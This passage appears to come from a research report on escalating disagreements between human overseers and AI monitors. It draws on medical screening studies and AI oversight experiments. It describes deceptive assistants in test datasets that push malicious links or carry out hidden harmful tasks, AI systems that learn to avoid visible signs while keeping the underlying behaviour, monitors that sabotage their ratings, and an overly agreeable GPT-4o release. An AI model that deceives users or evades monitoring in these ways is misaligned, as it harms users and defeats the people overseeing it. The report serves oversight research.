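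The agent rated 105 of those 467 readings higher than the majority did and 38 lower. Kim and colleagues had two physicians independently judge the 17 readings that the agent had rated at least two levels higher.

| Physician's own rating | First physician | Second physician | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| As high as the agent's, or higher | 7 | 11 | 11 |
| Between the clinicians' and the agent's | 8 | 5 | 6 |
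| The same as the clinicians' | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Kim and colleagues count the first two rows as support for the agent, which gives 88% and 94% before the discussion and 100% after it. Counting only the first row gives 41% and 65%. The middle row is evidence that the clinicians had rated the reading too low, but also that the agent had rated it too high.

The physicians didn't see each other's ratings at first, but they did see the clinicians' ratings and the agent's full written reasoning. The clinicians had spent a median of 7 to 28 seconds on each reading, depending on the person, and had only picked a level, without a written explanation. Some of the physicians' support for the agent may therefore reflect the quality of its argument rather than the accuracy of its rating.

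The selection also favoured the agent. The agent had rated all 17 cases higher than the clinicians had, so the physicians never judged the 38 cases in which it might have missed something. Choosing the widest gaps also tends to pick out cases that the clinicians happened to rate unusually low. The clinicians matched their own earlier ratings only 76% of the time on average, so a fresh rating of such cases would probably have been higher even without the agent. In 11 of the 17 cases, at least one of the three original clinicians had already given a rating within one level of the agent's.

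In one case, an 87-year-old woman with fluid retention had left hospital the day before and had gained more than 5 kg in about two days. The majority rated her weight "not an issue", the agent rated it urgent, and the physicians rated it urgent and emergency. The clinicians had a chart of her recent readings in front of them, so the majority seems to have overlooked the gain, a mistake that a slower second look could correct.

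Still, nobody checked what happened to the patients afterwards, so the study measures agreement among experts, not whether the escalations were needed. The company AnsibleHealth developed the agent and funded the study, and every author lists it as an affiliation. A fairer test would mix the 17 cases with others that the agent rated lower than, or the same as, the clinicians did, hide both ratings and the reasoning, and follow the patients to see who deteriorated.

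### A second person as tie-breaker

The simplest second look is another person's vote. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose having a person and an AI judge each case independently. Their verdict stands if they agree, and a second person decides if they don't, so at least one person approves every final verdict.

Suppose each person is right with probability p, the AI is right with probability q, and their errors are independent. The tree can reach the right answer in three ways, which correspond to the three terms of the formula:

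accuracy = pq + p²(1 − q) + p(1 − p)q

In the first, the person and the AI are both right. In the second, the first person is right, the AI is wrong and the tie-breaker sides with the first person. In the third, the first person is wrong and the tie-breaker sides with the AI. The share of cases that need a tie-breaker is:

disagreement rate = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

If people are right 75% of the time, the AI is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent, the first person and the AI are both right in 63.8% of cases. When they disagree, a second person breaks the tie, correctly siding with the first person in 8.4% of all cases and with the AI in 15.9%. This brings overall accuracy to 88%. The tie-breaker handles 32.5% of cases, so the organisation needs an average of 1.325 human judgments per case. A majority vote of three people would be right 84% of the time and need about 2.4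 judgments per case, if the third votes only when the first two disagree.

The tree also beats the AI alone here, even though the tie-breaker is less accurate overall than the AI, because the AI is less accurate in mismatches. It is right in 85% of all cases but only 65% of mismatches (0.2125 ÷ 0.325). If the tie-breaker's errors are independent, she is right in 75% of mismatches, the same as her overall accuracy. A tie-breaker improves on the AI only if she is right in more than 65% of mismatches.

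Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six existing sets of human and AI judgments, covering skin cancer, deepfake videos, criminal rearrest and world events. The tree was more accurate than a three-person majority vote on all six, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. But the AI alone was more accurate than the tree on every set.

Shared errors help explain that result. In five of the six sets, people's verdicts correlated more closely with each other's than with the AI's, as in the picture-labelling study by Steyvers and colleagues. So when the first person wrongly rejects a correct AI verdict, the second is more likely to make the same mistake than the formula assumes.

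### Tie-breakers compared with advised people

An organisation could skip the tie-breaker and show the first person the AI's answer instead. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared that approach with the tree on ten datasets, with almost 42,000 judgments by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying growths in the bowel, judging news headlines and spotting fake hotel reviews. The tree was more accurate on all ten datasets, by an average of 4.45 percentage points (range 0.2 to 6.6).

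The difference comes from the mismatches. In 21% of all cases, the AI was right and the first person wrong. Tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71% of these, while people who saw its advice adopted it in only 34%. In another 13% of cases, the AI was wrong and the first person right. Advised people did much better here, keeping their correct verdict 80% of the time, while tie-breakers rejected the AI's verdict only 47% of the time. The table shows these rates applied to 100 cases, 34 of them mismatches.

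| Who settles the mismatch | Right answers when the AI is right (21 cases) | Right answers when the AI is wrong (13 cases) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tie-breaker | 14.9 | 6.1 | 21.0 |
| The first person, after seeing the AI's advice | 7.1 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
| The AI, every time | 21 | 0 | 21 |
| The first person, every time | 0 | 13 | 13 |

By this rough sum, tie-breakers are 3.5 points ahead of advised people, fairly close to the 4.45 points estimated by the researchers' statistical model. They are also level with a rule of always following the AI. These figures are averages over very different tasks, and the tree beat the AI in some of them, but they suggest that much of the tree's advantage over advice comes from following the AI more often.

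Tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71% of mismatches when it was right and 53% when it was wrong, a difference of 18 points. For advised people, the rates were 34% and 20% respectively, a difference of 14 points. Berger and colleagues measure how well people tell good advice from bad with d′, a signal detection measure that converts the two rates to z-scores and subtracts the second from the first. On these pooled rates, d′ is about 0.48 for tie-breakers and 0.43 for advised people, so neither group was good at telling when the AI was wrong. The main difference between the groups was that advised people stuck to their own first answer.

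It follows that the better method depends on how often the AI is right in a mismatch. If that share is r, tie-breakers do better when:

0.71r + 0.47(1 − r) > 0.34r + 0.80(1 − r)

This holds when r is above 0.47, and in the ten datasets r was about 0.62. If an organisation's monitor was wrong in most of its disagreements with the overseer, the organisation would do better to show her the monitor's verdict and let her make the final decision.

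Explanations from the AI usually didn't close the gap. In 16 comparisons where the advice came with an explanation or extra information, the tree was clearly more accurate in 11, about equal in two and worse in three. The three worse results all involved fake hotel reviews, which people working alone identified correctly only 51% of the time, so the tie-breaker was probably close to guessing. Choosing a skilled tie-breaker helped a lot. People in the bottom third for accuracy gained 17 points over using AI advice when their tie-breaker came from the top third, and lost about one point when the tie-breaker came from the bottom third.

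Both papers simulated tie-breaking by pairing judgments that people had already made independently, so the "tie-breaker" had judged the case without knowing about any dispute. A real tie-breaker might look longer because she knows the case is contested, but she might also be swayed by knowing which verdict came from a senior colleague and which from a machine. The simulations measure the value of another independent vote, which is less than a hospital would expect from a proper review.

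### When another vote is not enough

Accuracy is also a poor measure when bad cases are rare, because it counts a missed attack and a needless alarm as one error each. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases, 100 of them bad, suppose a second overseer settles all 1,430 mismatches. She has the same error rates as the first, flagging 60% of bad cases and 10% of good ones. The table compares her results with those of the monitor alone and of the example's deeper review, which catches 80% of the bad cases it receives and clears all the good ones.

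| Rule | Bad cases caught | Good cases wrongly flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 80 | 495 | 94.9% |
| Second overseer, independent errors | 74 | 188 | 97.9% |
| Second overseer who shares the first one's misses | 67 | 188 | 97.8% |
| Deeper review of every mismatch | 83 | 50 | 99.3% |

Adding a tie-breaker raises accuracy by three points, but the process catches six fewer bad cases. She removes hundreds of false alarms but also overrules some of the monitor's correct flags. In the third row, she catches only 30% of the bad cases that the first overseer missed, and the number of bad cases lost by adding her more than doubles, to 13. Accuracy hardly changes, so an organisation that tracked only accuracy would not notice the additional losses.

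Lowering the monitor's threshold can shift this balance. Berger and colleagues point out that at the lowest setting, where the AI flags everything, a case gets through only if both people clear it. In the example, the two overseers would catch 84 bad cases if their errors were independent, but the second would have to judge 8,950 cases instead of 1,430. If she missed every bad case the first overseer missed, they would catch 72, fewer than the monitor catches alone.

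Experienced specialists reject correct warnings too. In a British study by Warren and colleagues, summarized by France's Institut national du cancer, 22 readers arbitrated 8,732 cases from a set of 50,000 women. The researchers had long-term follow-up on all the women, so they could tell which of the AI tool's rejected warnings had been correct. Arbitration removed many of the tool's false alarms, and one reader with the tool and arbitration was about as accurate as two human readers. But the arbitrators also overruled the tool on some women whose cancers were diagnosed later. Google's *How AI can improve breast cancer detection in the UK* describes this as a "critical tension" and calls for research on building specialists' trust in the tool, which Google developed.

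If specialists trusted the tool more, they would catch some of these cancers, but they would also let more false alarms through unless they learned which warnings to trust. The ten-dataset comparison suggests that learning that is difficult. A subtle cancer that one radiologist can't see may be just as hard for the next one to see on the same mammogram, however much they trust the tool.

Arbitration also takes a fair amount of time. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* estimates that replacing one of two readers with AI would raise the number of arbitration reads by 60%, from 7,740 to 12,408. Total reader time would still fall by 32%, because the AI would save so many first and second reads. The totals imply that the researchers counted each arbitration read as five ordinary ones. If each mismatch takes that much time, a service has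 good reason to ask what the arbitrator will have that the first reader lacked.

The evidence a reviewer needs depends on why the first person was wrong. If she was distracted or never opened the warning, a fresh look at the same material may be enough, as it was for the 26 missed diagnoses on the CT scans. If the material itself is misleading, it is likely to mislead the reviewer too, who therefore needs different evidence. For a mammogram, that could be an ultrasound or a biopsy. For the quiet patient on the ward, a blood test for infection would probably be more informative than a second nurse's impression. In the forecasting experiment, the supervising models likewise improved on the average forecast only when they ran new searches.

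The Swiss study of cancers diagnosed between screening rounds shows both the value and the limits of new evidence. Radiologists had noticed something at the previous screening in 26.1% of the women and discussed their cases at a consensus conference. Such conferences normally discuss only about 10% of cases, so the radiologists' suspicions were informative. But the conferences sent only about half of the women they discussed for further tests, and dismissed the rest after discussing the images. Some of the abnormalities may have been unrelated to the later cancer, and some of the cancers may have been too small to find. That could also explain why the women who did have further tests, 13.5% of the total, were not diagnosed at the time.

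## Does the idea work for overseeing AI systems?

No one appears to have published a direct test of a mismatch trigger on AI misconduct. Such a test would record people's quick verdicts and a monitor's scores on the same actions by AI agents, send the conflicts to reviewers, and count how many were real problems. Most experiments have instead tested a confidence rule, in which an AI rater (a model that judges another model's output) decides the cases where its confidence is high and leaves the rest to people.

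A confidence rule, which escalates when the monitor is unsure, misses cases where the monitor is confident but wrong. A mismatch rule, which escalates when a human overseer's intuition disagrees with the monitor, can catch these cases, but only if the overseer has already looked at everything the agent did. The confidence rule takes far less human time, and it works well if the monitor's confidence falls when it is wrong.

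*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes the closest scheme to a mismatch trigger, used for checking conversations with business chatbots. An AI judge and a human reviewer independently label each sampled conversation. If they agree, their label stands. If they disagree, a stronger reviewer decides after seeing both labels and the judge's reasoning, so a persuasive argument from the judge could sway the decision. The scheme is also designed to produce accurate labels rather than to find rare harm.

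*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) tested disagreement between two automated systems on 60 cases of possible fraud. A classifier's score gave the right verdict in 43 cases, and an AI agent that investigated each case was right in 39. The agent disagreed with the classifier in eight cases and was right in two. The classifier was wrong in 25% of the disagreements and 29% of the agreements (15 of 52), so disagreement did not help find its errors. The agent often gave a coherent explanation even when it changed a right verdict to a wrong one. Eight disagreements are a very small sample, but they show that a second judge can give a coherent explanation for disagreeing without adding information.

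### Fact-checking with an AI rater

The best-known test of the confidence rule comes from Google DeepMind. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) took 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models and asked whether each was accurate. Their AI rater searched the web, quoted evidence and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of valid runs that agreed with it as the rater's confidence. They also collected an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence from people recruited online, who had no particular skill in fact-checking.

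| Who rates the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI rater | 87.7% |
| AI rater, with people rating sentences where its confidence is 62% or less | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing the AI's evidence but not its verdict | 91.3% |

The combination beat the AI rater because people were right on 71.3% of the 280 low-confidence sentences, compared with 60.5% for the AI. That difference is about 30 sentences, or 1.6% of the total.

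However, the confidence rule missed most of the AI's mistakes. The published rates imply that the AI made about 236 errors, 111 of them in the 280 low-confidence sentences. The other 125 were in high-confidence sentences, which the rule never sent to people. A mismatch trigger could have caught some of these errors. People were right on about 82% of the high-confidence sentences. If their errors were independent of the AI's, they would have disagreed with it on about 372 of those sentences and been right in 103 of those disagreements, or 28%. The AI's error rate across all the high-confidence sentences was 7.6%, so a mismatch would have been a fairly strong signal of an AI error.

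The true figure is probably lower, because a misleading web page can fool both a person and an AI rater. The trigger would also have needed human verdicts on all 1,918 sentences instead of 280. People did online research and spent an average of about 2.4 minutes on each rating, so these were not gut judgments.

Jain and colleagues also compared nine ways of helping people with the low-confidence sentences. Showing people search results and quoted evidence, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, raised the average person's accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. This improved accuracy when the AI's verdict was right (79.3% compared with 71.3%) and did not reduce it when the verdict was wrong. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were 84–86% accurate when the AI was right, but significantly less accurate than unaided people when it was wrong. These two effects roughly cancelled out. A reviewer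 settling a mismatch may therefore do better with the monitor's evidence than with its verdict.

The researchers chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, which inflates the result, and some of the people who produced the 91.3% figure had practised in earlier rounds. The gains also may not last. In a later round, unaided individuals were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1% at the start. By then, showing people the evidence no longer helped, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

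### A wider range of tasks

A broader study found almost no gain from the confidence rule. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, with about 420 people recruited online, using questions on expert knowledge, factual accuracy, long texts and deception. On the 952 items kept for testing, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the majority vote of three people was right 49.9% of the time. The best combination reached 69.3%, or about four more correct answers than the AI alone.

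The study was too small to tell a gain of that size from no gain. The researchers estimated that it had about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small.

People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, so even a perfect rule for choosing between them would have reached only about 78% accuracy. The AI's confidence was too similar on right and wrong answers to identify those items, so the combined systems used the AI's answer 93–99% of the time. Disagreement would not have been an easy guide either, because when exactly one of the two was right, it was the AI about three times in four.

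Xu and colleagues also confirmed that showing people the AI's answers can mislead them. On items where the AI's confidence was lowest, people who saw its two most likely answers did 17.4 points better when its main answer was right. When its main answer was wrong, they did 5.3 points better, which could be due to chance, and 61% of them still adopted one of its suggestions.

### Recognising deceptive assistants

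The deception items most closely resemble what an organisation watching for misconduct would face. People and GPT-5-mini read records of AI assistants at work and judged, yes or no, whether the assistant's behaviour was suspicious. The items came from three collections.

| Collection | What the deceptive assistants did | AI right | People right, by majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Agenda | Steered a user towards an unsafe act, such as clicking a suspicious link | 81.7% | 83.3% |
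| SHADE-Arena | Carried out a harmful side task during routine office work | 57.8% | 42.2% |
| Web of Lies | Argued for a false answer | 81.7% | 73.3% |

The researchers tried 39 ways of measuring or adjusting confidence, and none separated the AI's right answers from its wrong ones noticeably better than chance. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) identifies the general weakness of sending uncertain cases to someone else, which is that it depends on the first judge recognising which cases need it.

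But people and the AI tended to make different mistakes. In Hidden Agenda, people noticed social manipulation, such as an assistant steering a conversation to get a researcher's email address, while the AI detected technical threats, such as suspicious links presented as learning materials. In SHADE-Arena, people noticed patterns familiar from everyday fraud, while the AI detected wrong amounts buried in routine payments.

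This makes a mismatch a plausible escalation trigger for possible deception. It doesn't depend on the AI's confidence, and it can pick out cases where a person recognises something the monitor overlooks. In Hidden Agenda, people were right slightly more often than the AI, so the AI was wrong in slightly more than half of their disagreements. It was wrong on only 18% of all items, so an AI error was much more likely when the two disagreed.

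SHADE-Arena is much less encouraging. People and the AI disagreed on 60% of its items. Combined with the accuracy figures in the table, this implies that the AI was wrong in about 37% of the disagreements and 50% of the agreements, so it was more likely to be wrong when people agreed with it. Although people and the AI made different mistakes, people made too many for their disagreement to help much in finding the AI's errors.

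The labels may be part of the problem. The researchers counted a SHADE-Arena record as innocent if the agent finished its main task but not the harmful one. If an agent tried to do harm and failed, a person who noticed the attempt would have been marked wrong.

None of this yet shows that the trigger works, because the researchers found the patterns by reading the disagreements afterwards, and nobody sent those cases to a reviewer. About two-thirds of the deception items were deceptive, whereas real misconduct is rare, so the false alarm rate matters far more in practice than it did in the study. The reported accuracy is consistent with a wide range of false alarm rates. In Hidden Agenda, 36 of 100 conversations were innocent, so with a 17% error rate, people could have flagged anywhere from none of the innocent ones to almost half. If one action in 10,000 is bad, a false alarm rate of 10%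 would produce about 1,000 needless flags for each bad action.

Different judges might also give quite different results. The people were not experts, and a larger model might miss different things than GPT-5-mini does. People spent about three minutes per item, so these weren't gut judgments. They could also use AI tools, though not rely on them exclusively, which may have made their answers less independent of the AI's.

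One failed experiment in the same study supports having someone judge a case as a whole. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini split each difficult item into smaller questions and ask people only about those where its confidence was low. In one conversation, a tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link while discussing gardening. The model wrote ten questions about weeds, plants and cats, but none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. The method got all 17 deception items in that test wrong.

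### When checking strengthens a mistake

Escalating a mismatch assumes that the deeper review is more reliable than the first two judgments. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, give a reason to doubt this when the reviewer has seen an AI's answer. They recruited 106 freelancers for 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated the probability of each answer, then saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". After about 20 minutes of researching the question online, they gave a final estimate.

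GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. After their research, participants were right on 73% or 74%, depending on whether the model had also given them a list of research suggestions. Their confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after the research, even on the 12 questions where it was wrong. It rose less on those questions, so the research had some value. But participants often treated a failure to find contrary evidence as support. One wrote that nothing had specifically disputed the AI's answer, so the only possible conclusion was that it was correct.

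Some of this may be reasonable, because finding no error is evidence that an answer is right if the search was thorough enough that it would normally expose one. But these participants didn't know the subjects well enough to search thoroughly. Experts judged that only 39% of the model's research suggestions for the 12 questions it got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

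A reviewer could make the same mistake when an overseer is suspicious and the monitor is not. A reviewer who starts from the monitor's clearance or the agent's own account of what it did may find plenty of details that support it in 20 minutes of checking. Even a small loss of accuracy matters. In the earlier example, human-only flags stopped being worth reviewing when the review caught 75% of bad cases instead of 80%.

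Recchia and colleagues also question an influential 2022 experiment in which people working with a chatbot outperformed both the chatbot and people working alone. They reanalysed the conversations and found that, on general-knowledge questions, people who answered correctly had sent fewer messages, and those who sent none did best. This pattern fits a simple strategy of answering the questions they knew and deferring to the AI on the rest, although harder questions may also have led to longer conversations.

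Suppose an overseer knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and the AI is right on 75% of the questions she knows and 75% of those she doesn't. If she answers the ones she knows and accepts the AI's answers to the rest, she gets 30% + 0.75 × 70%, or 82.5%, which beats the AI alone. But she catches no errors on questions she couldn't already answer. Once the AI can answer everything she can, she adds nothing, however many mistakes it still makes elsewhere. She would also stop disagreeing with it, so the organisation would lose its escalation trigger.

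### Disagreement between AI agents

A cheaper approach is to have several AI agents judge each case and escalate when they disagree. *Knowing When to Escalate* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026) tested a version of this on 1,000 online comments that human annotators had rated for hate speech. Five agents decided whether to keep or remove each comment and explained why. All five used the same small model, but their instructions stressed different concerns, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression.

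The researchers sorted the comments by whether at least four agents reached the same decision and whether their explanations were similar.

| Agents' explanations and decisions | Comments | Average human disagreement (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Similar explanations, split decision | 127 | 0.81 |
| Different explanations, split decision | 635 | 0.73 |
| Similar explanations, same decision | 41 | 0.59 |
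| Different explanations, same decision | 197 | 0.34 |

People disagreed most about comments on which the agents gave similar reasons for opposite decisions. This distinction helps narrow what to escalate, because escalating every disagreement would flag far too many comments. The agents split on 762 of the 1,000 comments, while the first row contains only 127. Using the explanations as well as the votes also identified the most contested comments better. Given one highly contested comment and one other, this method ranked the contested one higher 72% of the time, compared with 66% using votes alone.

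But the study tested whether the agents could predict disagreement between people, not whether a comment was harmful, so a comment that everyone recognises as a threat would score low. The agents also share whatever blind spots their model has. When Wawer and Chudziak gave all five agents the same instructions, the benefit of using their explanations vanished. They say a real escalation study with professional moderators is needed before anyone can claim the method is ready to use.

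More AI judges don't necessarily give better answers. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* describes an evaluation of a decision-support system for children's medicine in which panels of models agreed with physicians no more closely than the best single model did. An organisation could use a panel to choose which cases a busy overseer reviews, but a panel that reads the same log lacks any private information she might have.

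### A hunch that OpenAI overruled

There is at least one public example of a human-only flag about an AI system. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made ChatGPT too agreeable, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI said afterwards that its automated evaluations had generally looked good and that the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but that some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off. According to FXStreet (2025), the company released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later admitted that this was "the wrong call".

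Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting its tests over the testers' impressions. A second look might well have helped, because the company had no specific test for excessive agreeableness and could have built one. The AI newsletter Interconnects is more sympathetic, noting that a developer checks hundreds of signals before a release, that odd models are common, and that it can be very hard to work out what is wrong with them.

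The episode illustrates the idea well but is weak evidence for it. It became public because the release went badly, and no one has published a count of how often testers felt uneasy about models that turned out to be fine. Some testers were also more concerned about the model's tone and style than about its agreeableness, so a reviewer who investigated only their stated complaint might have missed the problem.

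According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI said in March 2026 that a monitor for its internal coding agents had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, as well as others. Employees can only report what they notice. If they had made only ten reports, a monitor that misses one bad case in five would have had about a one-in-nine chance of flagging all ten.

### What differs from medicine

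Much of the evidence in this report comes from hospitals, where illnesses produce the same signs however they are monitored. Kim and colleagues examined 105 readings that their triage agent had rated higher than clinicians did, and found recurring reasons for the difference, such as large swings in blood pressure and gradual worsening over several days. A hospital can learn from these reasons because next year's patients will have similar problems.

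An AI system may adapt to its observers. For instance, if developers train it to avoid whatever reviewers flag, it may learn to avoid the visible signs while keeping the underlying behaviour. The mismatch rate might not reveal this. In the earlier example, the overseer caught 60% of the 100 bad cases and the monitor 80%, independently of each other. Suppose the system changes so that the overseer catches only 30% and the monitor 40%.

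| Bad cases that are flagged by | Both | Only one | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the system adapts | 48 | 44 | 8 |
| After it adapts | 12 | 46 | 42 |

Reviewers would find about as many bad cases among the mismatches as before, while the number that neither the human nor the monitor flagged rose fivefold. The fall in cases flagged by both would look like an improvement in the system's behaviour. Studies of past cases can't measure this risk, because the system in them has already acted and can't respond to the trigger.

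Unlike a ward's scoring chart, which has nothing in common with the patient, an AI monitor may also come from the same family of models as the agent it watches and share its blind spots. Xu and colleagues warn about such shared weaknesses, and Jain and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable AI rater might deliberately sabotage its ratings. Both possibilities make the monitor's approval weaker evidence that a case is fine, so a person's independent suspicion becomes more valuable.

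The overseer may also be less able than the system. A nurse understands what a pulse of 130 means, but an overseer may not be able to follow an agent's code. The more the system's ability exceeds hers, the more of their disagreements will be her mistakes. She can still help by judging something simpler than the work itself, such as whether the agent had permission to move money. The people who read the SHADE-Arena records did worse than the AI overall, but they recognised some familiar kinds of fraud that it missed.

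AI models might also help a less able reviewer settle a dispute. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had pairs of models that disagreed on expert-level questions look for the exact point in dispute. Each model could keep its answer or adopt the other's, and a weaker model then gave the final verdict. The weaker model was right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% when the two models had to defend opposing answers. An overseer might find one disputed step easier to check than a whole chain of reasoning. But Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and someone looking for misconduct can't take that for granted.

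## How should the trigger be run when reviewers are scarce?

A mismatch trigger saves reviewers' time by never sending them a case that the overseer and the monitor both cleared. In the example of 10,000 cases, they both clear about 8,470, including 8 of the 100 bad ones. Unless the organisation samples these cleared cases separately, it won't find out about those 8, and its records will make the trigger look better than it is.

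### Errors that never reach the records

Suppose the organisation eventually learns the truth about every case that the overseer or the monitor flagged, and so knows of 92 bad cases. The monitor flagged 80 of them, so its catch rate appears to be 87% instead of the true 80%, and the overseer and monitor together appear to catch everything. If the overseer tends to share the monitor's misses, as in the altered example, the organisation learns of only 86 bad cases, and the monitor's apparent catch rate rises to 93% even though more bad cases get through.

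Statisticians call this verification bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that a test's sensitivity looks too high and its specificity too low when only people who test positive get the definitive examination. Specificity also looks too low in the example. Most of the good cases that reviewers see are there because someone flagged them wrongly, so the monitor appears to flag 34% of good cases when it really flags 5%.

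*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) works through an invented screening programme with 500 patients. The scan looks abnormal in 100 of them. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, which finds the disease in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds the disease in 5. Among the biopsied patients, the scan caught 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. But if the biopsied patients are typical of their groups, about 67 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans have the disease, and so do 50 of the 400 with normal scans. In that case, the scan caught about 67 of 117 cases, or 57%.

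This correction is fragile when reviewers find few misses. If two of the 40 patients had the disease instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%, and if only one did, it would be 87%. Cronin and Vickers also describe a real study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it had found no misses. A single miss would have lowered it to 70%.

### How many agreements to audit

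The remedy is to review a random sample of the cases that both judges cleared. The sample has to be random because the correction is valid only if nothing except the verdicts influenced which cases were reviewed. If reviewers pick cleared cases that look odd, they may find more bad ones, but they can't use the result to estimate how many remain.

A clean audit puts only an upper limit on the share of cleared cases that are bad. If that share is p, the chance that n random audits find no bad cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is roughly the highest rate compatible with a clean audit at 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons who have not yet had a particular adverse event. The table applies it to the example.

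| Audits, all clean | Highest plausible rate | Bad cases that could be hidden in each batch of 10,000 | Cost at 2 units per audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 85 | 600 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 25 | 2,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 8 | 6,000 |

After 300 clean audits, the overseer and monitor might still be missing almost as many bad cases as they catch. Those audits establish the 1% limit only if reviewers recognise every bad case. Reviewers who recognise only 80% of them would need 375 clean audits.

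In the example, just under 0.1% of the cleared cases are bad, so an audit of 300 would find none about three times in four. The estimated catch rate of the two judges together would then be 100%. If the audit found one bad case, that would imply about 28 in the whole group, and the estimate would be 77%. The true catch rate is 92%. A single audit of 300 is too small to measure the catch rate, but it could reveal a serious failure. If 5% of the cleared cases were bad, it would find about 15.

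An organisation can build up a larger sample by auditing perhaps 100 cleared cases from every batch. Reaching 3,000 would take 30 batches, and the results can be combined only if the monitor and the cases stay much the same. After a major update to an AI agent, the count should start again.

Auditors can also check riskier cases more often and still make the estimate, as long as every cleared case has a known chance of selection. Suppose they check one in ten of the cases that scored just below the monitor's threshold and one in a hundred of the rest. Each bad case they find in the first group then counts as 10, and each one in the second counts as 100.

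Audited agreements should get the same examination as mismatches. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots in which only 57 of the 131 patients with normal or near-normal scans had the definitive test. For the other 74, the researchers relied on whether signs of a clot appeared later. If reviewers investigate mismatches for an hour but skim the audited agreements, they will miss more of the bad cases among the agreements and wrongly conclude that agreement is safe.

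### Separate queues for the two kinds of mismatch

Scarce review time also raises the cut-off for escalating mismatches. The escalation rule's cut-off of 1.25% assumed a reviewer for every case above it. Suppose reviewers can take only 200 of the 1,430 mismatches. Suppose also that the organisation can use the monitor's score and the overseer's rating of her worry to split each kind of mismatch into a stronger and a weaker group, and that the stronger group contains half the bad cases of that kind.

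| Group | Cases | Bad cases | Share that is bad | Review slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor-only, high score | 100 | 16 | 16% | 100 |
| Human-only, strong worry | 95 | 6 | 6.3% | 95 |
| Monitor-only, lower score | 377 | 16 | 4.2% | 5 |
| Human-only, mild worry | 857 | 6 | 0.7% | 0 |

If reviewers start with the cases most likely to be bad, they see about 22 bad cases, compared with 6 if they picked mismatches at random. The last case they have time for has a 4.2% chance of being bad, so 4.2% is now the effective cut-off. The mild worries fall below even the original cut-off, so they wouldn't be escalated even if reviewers had time for everything.

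Ranking by the chance that a case is bad works here because every case has the same stakes and takes the same time to review. Otherwise the organisation should rank cases by expected benefit per hour:

chance the case is bad × chance that review catches it × harm avoided ÷ hours of review

Reviewers might then check an agent that can move money before one that can only edit a draft, even if the first agent's action is less likely to be bad.

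The two kinds of mismatch need separate thresholds because the monitor's scores and the overseer's worries are on different scales and go wrong separately. If a software update doubles the monitor's false alarms, the organisation can raise the threshold for monitor-only flags without affecting the overseer's flags. In a shared queue, the extra alarms would displace hers. A few review slots should also go to random cases from the lowest-ranked groups. If nobody reviews mild worries, the 0.7% will stay in the table even after the true rate has changed.

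### Rare targets and frequent false alarms

People who search for something rare often miss it. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first experiment on this, in which the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of trials containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, by 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from other items didn't reliably change. The size of the shift may be exaggerated, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which can be a sign of publication bias. Few of the experiments used targets as rare as one in 100, let alone one in 10,000.

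The same shift in the overseer would be hard to detect from the trigger's results. In the example, she might become more reluctant to flag cases, while remaining just as able to tell good from bad. If she flags only 3% of good cases instead of 10%, the standard signal detection model implies that she will flag about 36% of bad ones instead of 60%. Her lone flags fall from 952 to about 290, and the share that is bad doubles to 2.5%, so the trigger appears to be working better. But the number of bad cases that neither she nor the monitor flags rises from 8 to almost 13.

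Feedback can make the shift worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments where people were told after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people probably learn to expect nothing. But in some experiments where people sorted items without feedback, they began to include milder examples in a category as it became rarer. An overseer who gets no feedback might likewise gradually start flagging trivial oddities.

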